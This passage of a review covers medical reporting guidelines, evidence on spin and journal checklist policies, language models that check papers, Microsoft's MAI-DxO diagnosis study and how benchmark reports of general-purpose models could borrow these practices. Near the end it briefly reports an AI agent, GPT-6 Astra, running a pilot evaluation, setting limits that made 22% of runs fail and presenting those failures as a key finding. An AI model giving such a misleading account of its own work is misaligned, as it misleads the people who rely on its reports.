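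Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, more directly tested the effect of disclosing limitations. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with or without a limitations section. All the abstracts concluded that a treatment was beneficial, which the researchers left unchanged. The added section was typically 27 words long and covered problems such as small samples or a lack of blinding.

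Including the limitations made almost no difference to readers' confidence in the results, which averaged 4.4 out of 10 with them and 4.6 without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 0.4. Ratings of the treatment's benefit also barely changed. The trial was large enough to detect a fall of one point, so a big effect on readers like these is unlikely.

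These readers were unusually expert, however. All had authored clinical trials, and about half had written a systematic review. They had little confidence in the abstracts even without the added section, perhaps because they already assumed that such reviews have weaknesses. A less experienced reader might learn more from a stated limitation. On the other hand, the researchers put the limitations beside the conclusion, while most papers put them in the discussion section, which many clinicians never reach. Yun and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians read abstracts more than twice as often as whole papers.

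Spin may affect patients more. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin"*, gave patients and caregivers news stories about drug studies, with or without spin. On average, they rated the treatment's benefit 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without it for studies that had not yet involved patients, 7.6 and 5.8 for early trials, and 7.2 and 4.9 for later randomised trials. Most patients would struggle to correct for spin in a news story, because it seldom includes the details they would need.

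Many people now read research through a language model's summary. Yun and colleagues gave the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts to 22 language models. Spin raised every model's rating of the treatment's benefit by more than it had raised the experts' ratings, even for models that were good at detecting spin when asked to look for it. The best detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 97% of the abstracts correctly. The spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote. Three models that graded these summaries rated the treatments about 2.5 to 4.3 points more beneficial when the original abstract contained spin.

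All 22 models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The graders were also language models, so the experiment did not measure whether the summaries would mislead patients. Yun and colleagues found that suitable prompts could reduce the effect, which suggests some of these errors are avoidable, but someone who simply asks for a summary is unlikely to add one.

Disclosure alone therefore seems to protect ordinary readers only weakly. The evidence is indirect, because these experiments mostly concerned exaggerated treatment effects, and readers may find it easier to notice that a study took place in the wrong kind of clinic than to interpret a p value. Disclosure still helps people who check papers systematically. Dhiman and colleagues could identify unsupported recommendations for clinical use only because the papers showed which tests the authors had run.

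### Whether better-reported papers contain less spin

If complete reporting made authors more careful, papers that followed a checklist closely should contain less spin. Nagendran and colleagues measured both reporting and claims in the same 81 studies but did not compare the two. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* also covers both. It reports spin in 40 of the 51 abstracts whose main result was not statistically significant, so some fields have enough spin to make such a comparison possible.

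Only five of the 62 papers in Dhiman and colleagues' review named a reporting guideline that the authors had used. Three of those five included analyses that the authors had not specified in their methods. Two of the five, including one that cited TRIPOD, are among the review's examples of unjustified strong language. In that paper, the authors concluded from discrimination alone that their neural network "outperforms logistic regression". Five papers are too few to estimate a rate, and citing a guideline does not mean following it, but these cases show that authors can report using a guideline and still overstate their findings.

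A larger comparison could also give a misleading answer. Under SPIN-PM, reviewers can confirm spin only if the paper contains enough information to reveal the mismatch. Suppose two teams each test a model at a single hospital and then recommend it for all hospitals. The first team names the hospital, and the second describes its data only as "patient records". Reviewers could confirm the first team's overstatement but not the second's, so the better-reported paper would appear to contain more spin.

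## What happens when journals require a checklist

Authors mostly decide for themselves how closely to follow a reporting guideline, unless the journal they submit to has a policy on it. Some journals endorse a guideline, sometimes with only a sentence in their instructions to authors. Others require authors to submit a completed checklist showing the page where they report each item. A journal can also remind its peer reviewers to look for particular items, or have someone compare the checklist with the manuscript and ask for whatever is missing. Researchers have studied all of these policies, mainly for reports of treatment trials and animal experiments.

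### Publishing and endorsing a guideline

The mildest step is to publish a guideline. Abstracts on orthopaedic surgery hardly changed in the 18 months after TRIPOD+AI came out, but that is a short time. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to score 21,041 trial reports against CONSORT. The reports covered 27% of the items before 1990, 34% in the 1990s and 57% from 2010 onwards. CONSORT came out in 1996 and may explain some of the increase, but much else about medical research changed over those decades, and comparing periods cannot separate the causes.

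There is more evidence on endorsement. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane systematic review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. A journal counted as endorsing CONSORT if it published a supporting editorial, recommended or required CONSORT in its instructions, or made authors submit the checklist. Trials in endorsing journals did better than trials elsewhere on 25 of 27 measures of reporting, and five of the differences were statistically significant. For example, trial reports in endorsing journals were 1.8 times as likely to explain adequately how the next patient's treatment assignment was concealed, and 1.6 times as likely to explain the sample size.

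Two items that matter a great deal for scope showed no such benefit. Authors described the treatment equally well in endorsing and non-endorsing journals (a ratio of 1.00, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.05). They described the eligibility criteria slightly less well in endorsing journals (0.95), but the interval runs from 0.56 to 1.62, so a large effect in either direction is possible.

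*Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* cites a review of endorsement across nine guidelines, which was inconclusive.

### Stricter editors and better authors

None of the evaluations in the Cochrane review was a randomised experiment. Turner and colleagues, four of whom helped to run CONSORT or worked for it, acknowledge that differences between journals' editorial policies and general improvement over time could both have affected the results. Suppose Journal A has strict editors and endorses a checklist in 2010, while Journal B has more relaxed editors and never endorses it. Journal A's articles could be more complete than Journal B's because of its editors, and more complete after 2010 than before because reporting was improving generally.

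| Share of items reported | 2008 | 2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal A (endorses in 2010) | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Journal B (never endorses) | 50% | 55% | 5 points |

Journals A and B both improved by 5 points, so endorsement may have achieved nothing. A researcher needs all four figures to see this. Comparing only the two journals in 2012 shows a gap of 20 points, which the researcher may attribute to the checklist. Comparing only journal A before and after endorsement shows its gain but not journal B's equal gain.

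Journals that require a checklist may differ from others in their authors as well as their editors. A team with an experienced statistician is likely to write a fuller report and to get it into a demanding journal, whether or not it requires a checklist. This may be why AI trials in journals that required CONSORT 2010 also did better on items that CONSORT 2010 does not contain.

*Family medicine journals' endorsement of reporting guidelines and clinical trial registration* describes an early comparison in which reports improved more at three journals that adopted CONSORT (the *BMJ*, *JAMA* and *The Lancet*) than at *The New England Journal of Medicine*, which did not. Because only one journal in the comparison had not adopted CONSORT, any change in its editors' habits would look like an effect of not adopting it.

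Journals' endorsements also vary widely in strength. The leading kidney journals all mention CONSORT, but according to *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis*, some say authors "must" follow it and others only "encourage" them to. Firm requirements are uncommon; only six of 43 family medicine journals required CONSORT. AI checklists have even less backing, at least in neurology. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 97 of 100 journals mentioned AI in their instructions to authors, but only one endorsed a reporting guideline for AI studies.

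*Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* (2025) notes that journals could in principle be randomly assigned to adopt policies such as requiring a checklist. In practice, researchers have usually randomised which manuscripts were subject to the policy, often within a single journal.

### A compulsory checklist that nobody checks

*A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested a compulsory checklist for ARRIVE, the guideline for reporting animal experiments, at *PLOS ONE*, a very large open-access journal. The trial randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts to normal handling or to the checklist. Authors in the checklist group received an email saying that their manuscript could not go forward until they returned a completed checklist with page numbers, but the journal let manuscripts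 through if authors ignored two requests. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the study.

The journal accepted 672 of the manuscripts, and trained assessors scored them on 38 requirements without knowing which group each came from. No paper in either group met all 38. Only one requirement showed a statistically significant improvement: 74% of papers in the checklist group fully described husbandry conditions, such as lighting and food, compared with 52% in the other group. In both groups, 78% of papers met the ARRIVE item closest to scope, which covers whether the findings are likely to apply to other species or systems. The checklist also added three days to the median time that manuscripts spent in the editorial office.

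The trial could have missed modest gains, because the researchers designed it to detect rises of about 20 percentage points in a single item. For instance, 42% of papers in the checklist group reported whether animals were assigned at random, compared with 29% in the other group, but Hair and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. They also cite a more favourable, non-randomised comparison, in which reporting improved at ten Nature journals that began requiring a different checklist when authors revised their papers.

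At *PLOS ONE*, nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. A page number on a checklist shows only where the authors think they have reported something. *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported* (Blanco, Biggane and colleagues, 2018) looked at 12 trials in three journals that publish authors' checklists beside their papers. Six of the trials needed a special version of CONSORT, and none of their authors had used it. Among the other six, only one paper matched its checklist on all six items the researchers examined.

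In one case, the authors had ticked the checklist item on concealing the next assignment. They reported making a card for each possible order of tests and picking one blindly for each participant. This does not explain how they kept the order hidden until the tests began, or show that they settled it beforehand. Twelve papers are too few to estimate how common such mismatches are, but the reasons Blanco and colleagues suggest would apply widely. Authors may misread an item, and editors may take a completed form as proof that the paper is complete.

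### Writing tools, reminders and expert checks

Other trials gave authors or reviewers more help. Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, worked with 46 journals that endorsed CONSORT but did not require a checklist. The journals sent authors who were revising a paper to a website. Half of these authors received a checklist tailored to their type of trial, and the rest could only generate a diagram of patient numbers.

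*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which reviewers received an extra email asking them to check ten important and often neglected reporting items. One covered reports of trial results at seven journals, and the other covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open*.

Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020) went furthest in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*. *BMJ Open* already required a CONSORT checklist. A doctoral student who knew CONSORT well compared eight checklist items with the manuscript, then wrote specific requests, such as asking authors to say exactly who was blinded instead of just calling the trial "double-blind". The editor sent these requests to the authors with the ordinary reviews.

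The table puts the results on a common scale, the share of assessed items that papers reported adequately.

| Policy | Manuscripts analysed | Without it | With it | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory checklist (Hair and colleagues) | 672 | 36.8% | 39.5% | 2.7 (medians, no interval given) |
| Tailored checklist (Hopewell and colleagues) | 197 | 47% | 51% | 4 (−2 to 10) |
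| Reminder to reviewers, trial results (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 66.6% | 69.3% | 2.7 (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Reminder to reviewers, protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 45.6% | 46.1% | 0.5 (−5.2 to 6.3) |
| Expert compares checklist and text (Blanco and colleagues, 2020) | 24 | 71% | 88% | 18 (4 to 32), adjusted for starting scores |

Only the expert's check made a clear difference. Hopewell and colleagues had hoped for a gain of 15 points. They analysed fewer manuscripts than planned, but their confidence interval still rules out a gain that large. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers may be too busy for another task and may know no more about reporting guidelines than authors do. Alternatively, reviewers may have pointed out the missing items and authors ignored them.

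The expert's requests were probably harder to ignore because they named the missing detail and came with the editor's decision. Six of the nine manuscripts that authors revised after his check adequately reported all eight items. Before review, manuscripts in both groups had adequately reported fewer than five of the eight on average, although every author had submitted a completed checklist.

Still, 24 manuscripts from one journal are a small basis for a policy. The journal rejected six of them after the first round of review, so Blanco and colleagues had to estimate their final scores. The effect disappears under the least favourable assumptions, but these are implausible because they require every manuscript in the comparison group to reach full marks, which only one of the nine revised ones did.

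An earlier trial, in which a statistician reviewed papers against reporting guidelines, provides some support. Speich and colleagues say it showed a strong improvement, but Blanco and colleagues call the effect slight and smaller than expected. Speich and colleagues recommend that journals hire expert checkers, as the journal *Trials* has done.

The eight items covered methods and results, so the trial cannot show whether an expert could also persuade authors to narrow a conclusion. The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript, so a journal that received 1,000 trial reports a year would need about 1,450 hours of an expert's time to check those eight items.

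### Checking with language models

Language models could greatly reduce the work of such checks. Their accuracy varies between studies, and it can look high partly because most papers report most items. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 150 trials that experts had scored on 37 items. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best, was right 80.6% of the time. But a program that always answered "reported" would have been right 69.7% of the time, because the experts had judged that share of the items to be adequately reported. The best models' kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.28.

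An editor mainly wants to know what is missing, and the models were poor at detecting this. Their best F1 score for finding inadequately reported items was 0.385, where 1 is perfect and both false alarms and missed omissions lower the score. For example, when a paper didn't mention changes to the trial's methods, models often classed the item as not applicable, while the experts counted it as an omission. Models also seem to overestimate adherence to PRISMA, the guideline for systematic reviews. *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025) cites an earlier evaluation in which their estimates were 23% to 30% higher than those of human experts.

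Srinivasan and colleagues report more encouraging figures. Their four models were right 67% to 84% of the time on 50 trials. They chose GPT-4o-mini for the large survey, and when people checked its judgements on 70 papers, 81% were correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong.

According to that model, only 1.6% of the 21,041 trial reports discussed external validity. This would be a large gap in the reporting of scope, but the figure may depend as much on the model as on the papers. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, had three models score the same 20 trials. The average score was 80.8% from ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Generalisability was among the items on which the models differed most. No human scored the papers, so it is unclear which model was most accurate. A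 journal that required a score of 90% would have passed five of the 20 trials if it used ChatGPT-4o and none if it used either of the other models.

AI-specific items seem particularly hard to assess. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, the best of six models from 2023 and 2024 matched human ratings on 86.5% of CONSORT-AI items, but on the eligibility criteria for input data the six averaged 48.8%, about the same as a coin toss. They also did badly on the items covering the system's version and error analysis. Trial reports often omit these details, so the models were weakest where an editor would most need help. Two teams of human raters agreed only fairly well on the same trials (a kappa of 0.65), which suggests that unclear items are part of the problem. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026)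 uses disagreements between people and models to find ambiguous items in another checklist and reword them.

More recent models have the same weakness to some degree. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on 17 observational studies in rheumatology. The models agreed completely with human reviewers on standard formatting elements but less well on complex points of method. Stronger models released since then may do better. For now, it would be sensible to have a model list possible omissions and a person confirm them.

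Some tools instead fill in the checklist for the author. *RAPID* (2025) does this for CONSORT and CONSORT-AI. This could save authors a tedious job, but if the model tends to mark items as "reported", editors will receive more completed checklists that do not match the paper.

### Whether there are too many guidelines

To follow a guideline, an author must first find it among the hundreds in the EQUATOR library. A team that tests an AI system by randomising whole clinics would need CONSORT 2025, CONSORT-AI and the extension for trials that randomise groups. Hopewell and colleagues, who include developers of CONSORT, wrote in their 2016 paper that the proliferation of extensions makes them difficult to apply. In their trial, authors chose an unnecessary extension or missed one they needed for almost a quarter of the manuscripts.

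Journal staff can also struggle to identify reports of randomised trials. Cobo and González (2016), in *Taking advantage of unexpected WebCONSORT results*, note that about a third of the manuscripts editorial staff selected for the WebCONSORT study were not such reports. Hair and colleagues conclude from their own trial that guidelines should generally have fewer items, and that journals might start with the few most important ones.

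The people who maintain the guidelines accept that authors have trouble finding the right one, and have mainly responded by making it easier to find. The extensions exist because a general checklist leaves out details that readers need, such as the version of an algorithm, so the UK EQUATOR Centre built GoodReports, a website that directs authors to the right guideline. Others are automating the choice. *CheckSupport* (2026) uses a language model on the author's own computer to select and complete a checklist.

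Pointing authors to reporting guidelines has not yet produced better papers. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, report that in pilot work, authors did not seem to improve their manuscripts after GoodReports recommended a guideline at submission. Users said that checklists were not well suited to use while writing. The centre then built the guidance into templates that authors could fill in as they wrote, and tested these in a randomised trial, which found no reliable evidence that they helped.

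This evidence favors the critics on whether authors can use so many checklists, although nobody seems to have tested a short guideline against a long one. The one policy that clearly worked in these trials was the expert's check at *BMJ Open*, which covered only eight items and did not rely on authors to interpret them correctly.

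## Medical guidelines for large language models and chatbots

Unlike a prediction model or a diagnostic test, which does one job, a large language model can summarise a hospital letter, answer a question about vaccines or suggest a diagnosis, and a good result on one task is weak evidence about the others. Medical researchers published two checklists for such models in 2025. TRIPOD-LLM covers studies of language models in healthcare generally, and CHART (the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) covers studies of chatbots that give health advice.

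According to the radiology paper *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, older checklists also fit language models poorly for technical reasons. A language model can give different answers to the same input because it picks each piece of text partly at random. Developers also train these models on vast amounts of public text, so researchers may not know whether that text included their test questions.

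### TRIPOD-LLM: a common core and items for particular tasks

Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) set out the checklist in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, published in *Nature Medicine*. It extends TRIPOD+AI and has 19 main items with 50 subitems. Every study must report on 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems. Whether the rest apply depends on the study's design (for example, whether the team built a model or only evaluated one) and on the model's task, such as classification, summarising, conversation or forecasting an outcome.

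Suppose a team uses a commercial model to shorten hospital discharge letters for family doctors. Like every other team, it names the task and the intended users, says where the letters came from, identifies the model and discusses limitations. Because the task is summarising, it also describes how it prepared the letters beforehand. It can skip the items on fine-tuning because it did none.

A team that wrote prompts for a model reports how it designed and selected them, and which data it used. If the team tried 30 prompts on 100 letters and reported the best score on those same letters, the score would probably be too high, much as a diagnostic test's accuracy would be if its threshold were chosen on the same patients used to evaluate it. The team also reports settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

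Authors give the model's name, its version and the date its training ended. For a closed model, which only the company can inspect, they also give the date they ran it. They state the dates of the oldest and newest text in their development and evaluation data. A reader can then see, for example, that a model whose training ended in 2025 may have memorised the answers to test questions that had been online since 2023.

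**Human oversight.** In the discussion section, authors should define the intended use, including the input, the user and how far the model acts on its own. More errors are acceptable in a summary of a discharge letter if a doctor checks it against the letter than if it goes straight into the patient's record. When people judge the model's output, authors should describe their qualifications, their instructions and how well they agreed with each other.

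Authors choose performance measures that suit the task and explain how these relate to real use. This matters for summaries because some automatic measures count the words a summary shares with a correct one, so a summary that dropped the "no" from "no evidence of cancer" would score almost perfectly.

Gallifant and colleagues call TRIPOD-LLM a living document, meaning that they intend to revise it as the technology changes. The usual process is slow. Nine years passed between TRIPOD 2015 and TRIPOD+AI, and in that time language models went from a research subject to a product that patients use at home. But frequent revision makes adherence harder to track. Researchers who assessed covid-19 papers with two versions of TRIPOD could not safely compare the totals, and anyone who tracks adherence to TRIPOD-LLM over several years may have the same trouble unless papers name the version of the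 checklist they used.

Even this broad checklist leaves gaps, and *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* is a plan for another one, for researchers who use language models to analyse interviews and other qualitative data.

### CHART: studies of health advice

CHART is narrower, covering studies that evaluate how well a chatbot summarises medical evidence or gives health advice. *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (CHART Collaborative, 2025) lists its 12 items and 39 subitems. The Delphi survey had 531 participants, and a panel of 48 then settled the list.

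Many of the items concern the conversation itself. Authors provide their prompts and explain how they developed them. They also state how they accessed the chatbot (through its website, for example), when and where they did so, and whether they put each question in a separate chat. A chatbot's answer can depend on earlier messages in the same chat. If a team asks about chest pain after ten questions about panic attacks, the chatbot may be more likely to suggest panic. Authors also supply the chatbot's responses so that readers who doubt the scoring can repeat it.

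Reviewers of clinical trials had trouble deciding what counts as an error in a conversation. CHART lets authors decide but requires them to state their decision. They must define the reference standard for a good answer, such as a clinical guideline, and describe who compared the responses with it. In the results, they must explain how wrong answers differed from the standard and whether any could cause harm. Two chatbots can both be wrong in 5% of answers, but one that recommends unnecessary check-ups is much safer than one that tells people with a stroke to rest.

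Neither checklist requires a team to test a chatbot on the public. A team can comply with CHART by reporting that three surgeons wrote and typed in all the questions, so readers know that the result concerns surgeons' questions.

### Questions and written cases in place of patients

The terms for scoping a claim still apply when the inputs are questions, but they refer to different things. Suppose a company offers the adults with diabetes in the invented eye study a chatbot that answers their questions about eye disease.

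| Term | Study of the eye model | Study of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | Adults with diabetes in the country | The questions those adults would ask, in their own words |
| Sampling frame | Registers of twelve clinics | A list of questions that specialists wrote or, better, a log of patients' messages |
| Exclusions | Unreadable photographs | Questions the team found too vague to score |
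| Reference standard | Diagnosis by a panel of eye specialists | A clinical guideline, or specialists' ratings of each answer |

Suppose the team tests the chatbot on 40 questions that specialists wrote, and 36 of the answers are acceptable. The chatbot scores 90%, but this score gives every question equal weight. If the four questions it got wrong make up 40% of what patients ask, only 60% of patients' enquiries would get an acceptable answer. Asking each question five times would produce 200 answers and show how consistent the chatbot is, but the sample would still be 40 questions.

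Exam questions are further from clinical practice because they supply the relevant facts and usually a list of possible answers. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, argue that such exams can overstate a model's competence by hiding weaknesses such as settling on a diagnosis too early or ordering tests indiscriminately.

When researchers test a model on written cases or images, the conditions they leave out matter a great deal. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review of research on diseases of the mouth, describes a test on 128 cases of oral lichen planus, an inflammatory condition. ChatGPT-4o recognised 76 of them (59%), and 99 (77%) after the researchers gave it a description of the disease. Because every case in the set had the disease, the results don't show whether the model became better at recognising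 it or just more likely to give that diagnosis for any case.

The unit of a study is sometimes a document or a judgement. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, which follows TRIPOD-LLM, evaluates a model that helps reviewers judge the quality of clinical trials. Its training data are 4,321 assessment records, each covering one aspect of one trial. Because the same trial can appear in several records, they are a narrower base than 4,321 trials would be. The same problem arises with medical records if some patients contribute several documents.

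### What papers on language models report

*Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data* reviews nine studies that used language models to pull facts such as tumour size out of breast cancer pathology reports. The reviewers scored the studies against TRIPOD+AI because they had registered their plan and begun the assessment before TRIPOD-LLM was available. They had to adapt the checklist, which was written for prediction models. They suggest that TRIPOD-LLM may better capture how researchers wrote prompts, set the temperature and identified the model version, so readers can learn little about those details from the review's scores.

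The review found gaps in reporting on fairness. It also found that only four of the nine studies made their code available and two had registered a protocol. Eight did not mention involving patients or the public.

The review also shows that an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a description of the task. The best model in each study that reported accuracy scored between 87.7% and 97.4%, but one study extracted a single yes-or-no fact and another extracted 229 fields. Some studies counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Only one study tested a model on reports from an institution that had not supplied development data, and it used 53 reports.

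In a study at the Mayo Clinic, the best model's accuracy was 99.0% on artificial test cases and 87.7% on real reports. The review describes this as a gap between controlled tests and practice, which is probably right, but the two figures measure different things. The artificial cases included facts that were present and facts that were absent. The real reports had only facts that were present, so the 87.7% is a sensitivity. The review's table gives the model's sensitivity as 97.8%, apparently on the artificial cases. If so, sensitivity fell by about ten points between the artificial cases and the real reports.

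Another study reports that GPT-4o was 96.1% accurate and a human annotator 95.4%. The researchers built the reference standard by comparing GPT-4o's answers with that annotator's and having a physician settle disagreements. As with the software for pulmonary embolism, shared mistakes counted as correct, which could inflate both scores. The comparison also includes only one annotator, so it is weak support for a claim that GPT-4o matches human annotators in general.

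*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies of kidney medicine, used TRIPOD-LLM. Most of the studies adequately described their background and objectives. Many gave incomplete information about their data and left out details of the model and prompts. Few addressed the context in which doctors or patients would use the model.

Reporting on chatbots was worse before CHART. Its developers first reviewed 137 studies of chatbot health advice, and all but one did not give enough information to identify the model version.

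None of these reviews compares papers from before and after the new checklists, so none can show whether the checklists have improved reporting. Some authors have begun to use them. *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, for example, includes a completed TRIPOD-LLM checklist that lists the section covering each item.

### Microsoft's study of simulated diagnosis

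In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study published the same day in *Science*. The study tested MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), which makes one language model play a panel of doctors. One role keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and others watch costs and check for mistakes. Nori and colleagues had described an earlier version in a 2025 preprint. Two of them, Xiaoxuan Liu and Viknesh Sounderajah, had led the development of the reporting guidelines CONSORT-AI and STARD-AI.

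The main cases came from a series in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which doctors work through a difficult diagnosis. Nori and colleagues used 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025, so they could not pick cases that suited the system. Each test began with two or three sentences about the patient. The system, or a physician typing into the same kind of chat, then asked questions and ordered tests before committing to one diagnosis.

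A second language model, called the gatekeeper, had the full case file and answered the requests. If someone ordered a test that the real patient never had, it generated a plausible made-up result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. Physicians in the preprint study reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but after discussion they judged that none gave away the diagnosis. A third model scored each final diagnosis against the published one from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counted as correct. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of physicians who graded a sample, and in most of the few disagreements the model was too strict.

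EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the main results from the announcement. MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

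The checklists' questions show what these figures refer to:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which cases? | 304 difficult published cases, and a set of more typical emergency cases |
| In what setting? | A typed simulation in which a language model supplies the findings |
| Which system? | MAI-DxO, which can run on different language models and in cheaper or more thorough versions |
| Compared with whom? | Individual generalist physicians, with no specialists or hospital teams |
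| What outcome? | Agreement with the expected diagnosis, and the estimated cost of tests |
| What oversight? | None during a case, since the system chose its own questions and tests |

Anyone who quotes a figure for "MAI-DxO" should name the underlying model and the version. In the preprint, MAI-DxO ran on OpenAI's o3, now an old model. Its accuracy was 79.9% in a version that limited spending to about $2,400 a case and 85.5% in one that combined several panels and spent about $7,200. With a simple prompt and no panel, o3 scored 78.6% at about $7,850. The panel therefore saved a lot of money but added little accuracy to o3, though it helped weaker models more.

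The comparison with physicians depended heavily on their working conditions. The preprint study recruited 21 physicians in the US and the UK, 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. They scored 20%, but Nori and colleagues did not allow them to consult colleagues or search online, where they might have found the published cases. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, a Microsoft post from June 2025 (King and Nori, 2025), put the system's accuracy at more than four times that of experienced physicians. By October 2026, the claim in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, a Reuters report (Lapid, 2026), was "more than twice as accurate". The system's score had hardly changed, and most of the difference came from letting the physicians look things up.

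Some of the published cases may also have been in a model's training data. To check this, Nori and colleagues kept the 56 most recent cases out of development. Most of these were published after the models' training had ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the rest. This is good evidence that memorised cases do not explain the preprint's results.

A conclusion that fits this evidence might read: "In a typed simulation, MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of difficult cases from one medical journal, compared with 36% for generalist physicians working alone with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reached 80%, compared with 47%. The study did not test whether the system improves patients' care or health." That result is impressive, and the emergency cases make it more relevant to ordinary medicine than the preprint's result.

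"Building Medical Superintelligence" suggests much more than the study tested. The title names a goal rather than strictly a finding, but a reader who sees it above the 83% could easily take the figure as evidence of superintelligence in medicine as a whole. Medicine also involves examining patients, treating them and deciding when not to treat them, and the simulation measured none of these. The titles of the preprint and the benchmark mention only sequential diagnosis, which is what the researchers tested.

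The preprint's text is less consistent. Under a heading that refers to "superhuman performance", Nori and colleagues ask whether a single doctor is the right comparison, since generalists would normally refer such cases to specialists. They also state that their results "do not yet establish the clinical efficacy" of the system. They note that they could not measure false positives, because none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that scored well on the journal's cases could still send people for needless scans and biopsies if it kept looking for a rare disease in a family doctor's surgery, where many patients have nothing serious.

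Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will use MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This would replace the gatekeeper with real people, who can forget details or describe them badly. The study may not test the system in an unfamiliar hospital, because *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, lists a set of cases from MIMIC, a database of records from the same medical centre. These appear to be the emergency cases. The comparison would measure the accuracy of the system's assessments, but finding out whether patients do better would still take a trial.

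## What would carry over to evaluating general-purpose models

Companies offer general-purpose models, such as large language models, for many tasks instead of one intended use. Developers and outside evaluators mostly measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They publish the scores in model reports (also called system cards), on leaderboards and in blog posts, usually without going through a journal.

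Suppose a company announces that its model, M, "does legal research at expert level". Its evidence is that M correctly answered 80% of 500 multiple-choice questions from an online question bank for law students. An editor who knew the clinical checklists could quickly list what is missing from this claim. But some checklist items depend on things a general-purpose model lacks, and others need rewording before an evaluator could use them.

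### Items that carry over almost unchanged

The easiest items to reuse are those that identify what researchers tested. CONSORT-AI requires researchers to state the version of the algorithm, and the company can just as easily state which version of M answered the questions. It should also identify the version of the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, gives an example. When OpenAI tested its o3 model on ProtocolQA, a benchmark about laboratory procedures, it replaced the multiple-choice format with open-ended questions to make the test harder and more realistic. A reader who knew only the benchmark's name might wrongly compare o3's score with older multiple-choice scores.

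Dates matter for a similar reason. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 on this index in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 166 in Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anyone who quotes a figure for Fable 5.1 therefore needs to say when Epoch published it.

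Confidence intervals also carry over, but evaluators should add the number of runs, because a language model's answers vary.

Evaluators can report excluded items much as trial authors report excluded patients, by counting the questions they dropped and the runs that crashed, ran out of time or ended in a refusal. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra carried out on other models. Astra set the text limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human evaluator could make the same mistake, and readers can catch it only if the report counts runs without an answer separately.

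Error analysis also needs little change. If 60 of the 100 questions M got wrong were about filing deadlines, a law firm would know to check M's answers on that topic. It could not learn this from the 80% score alone.

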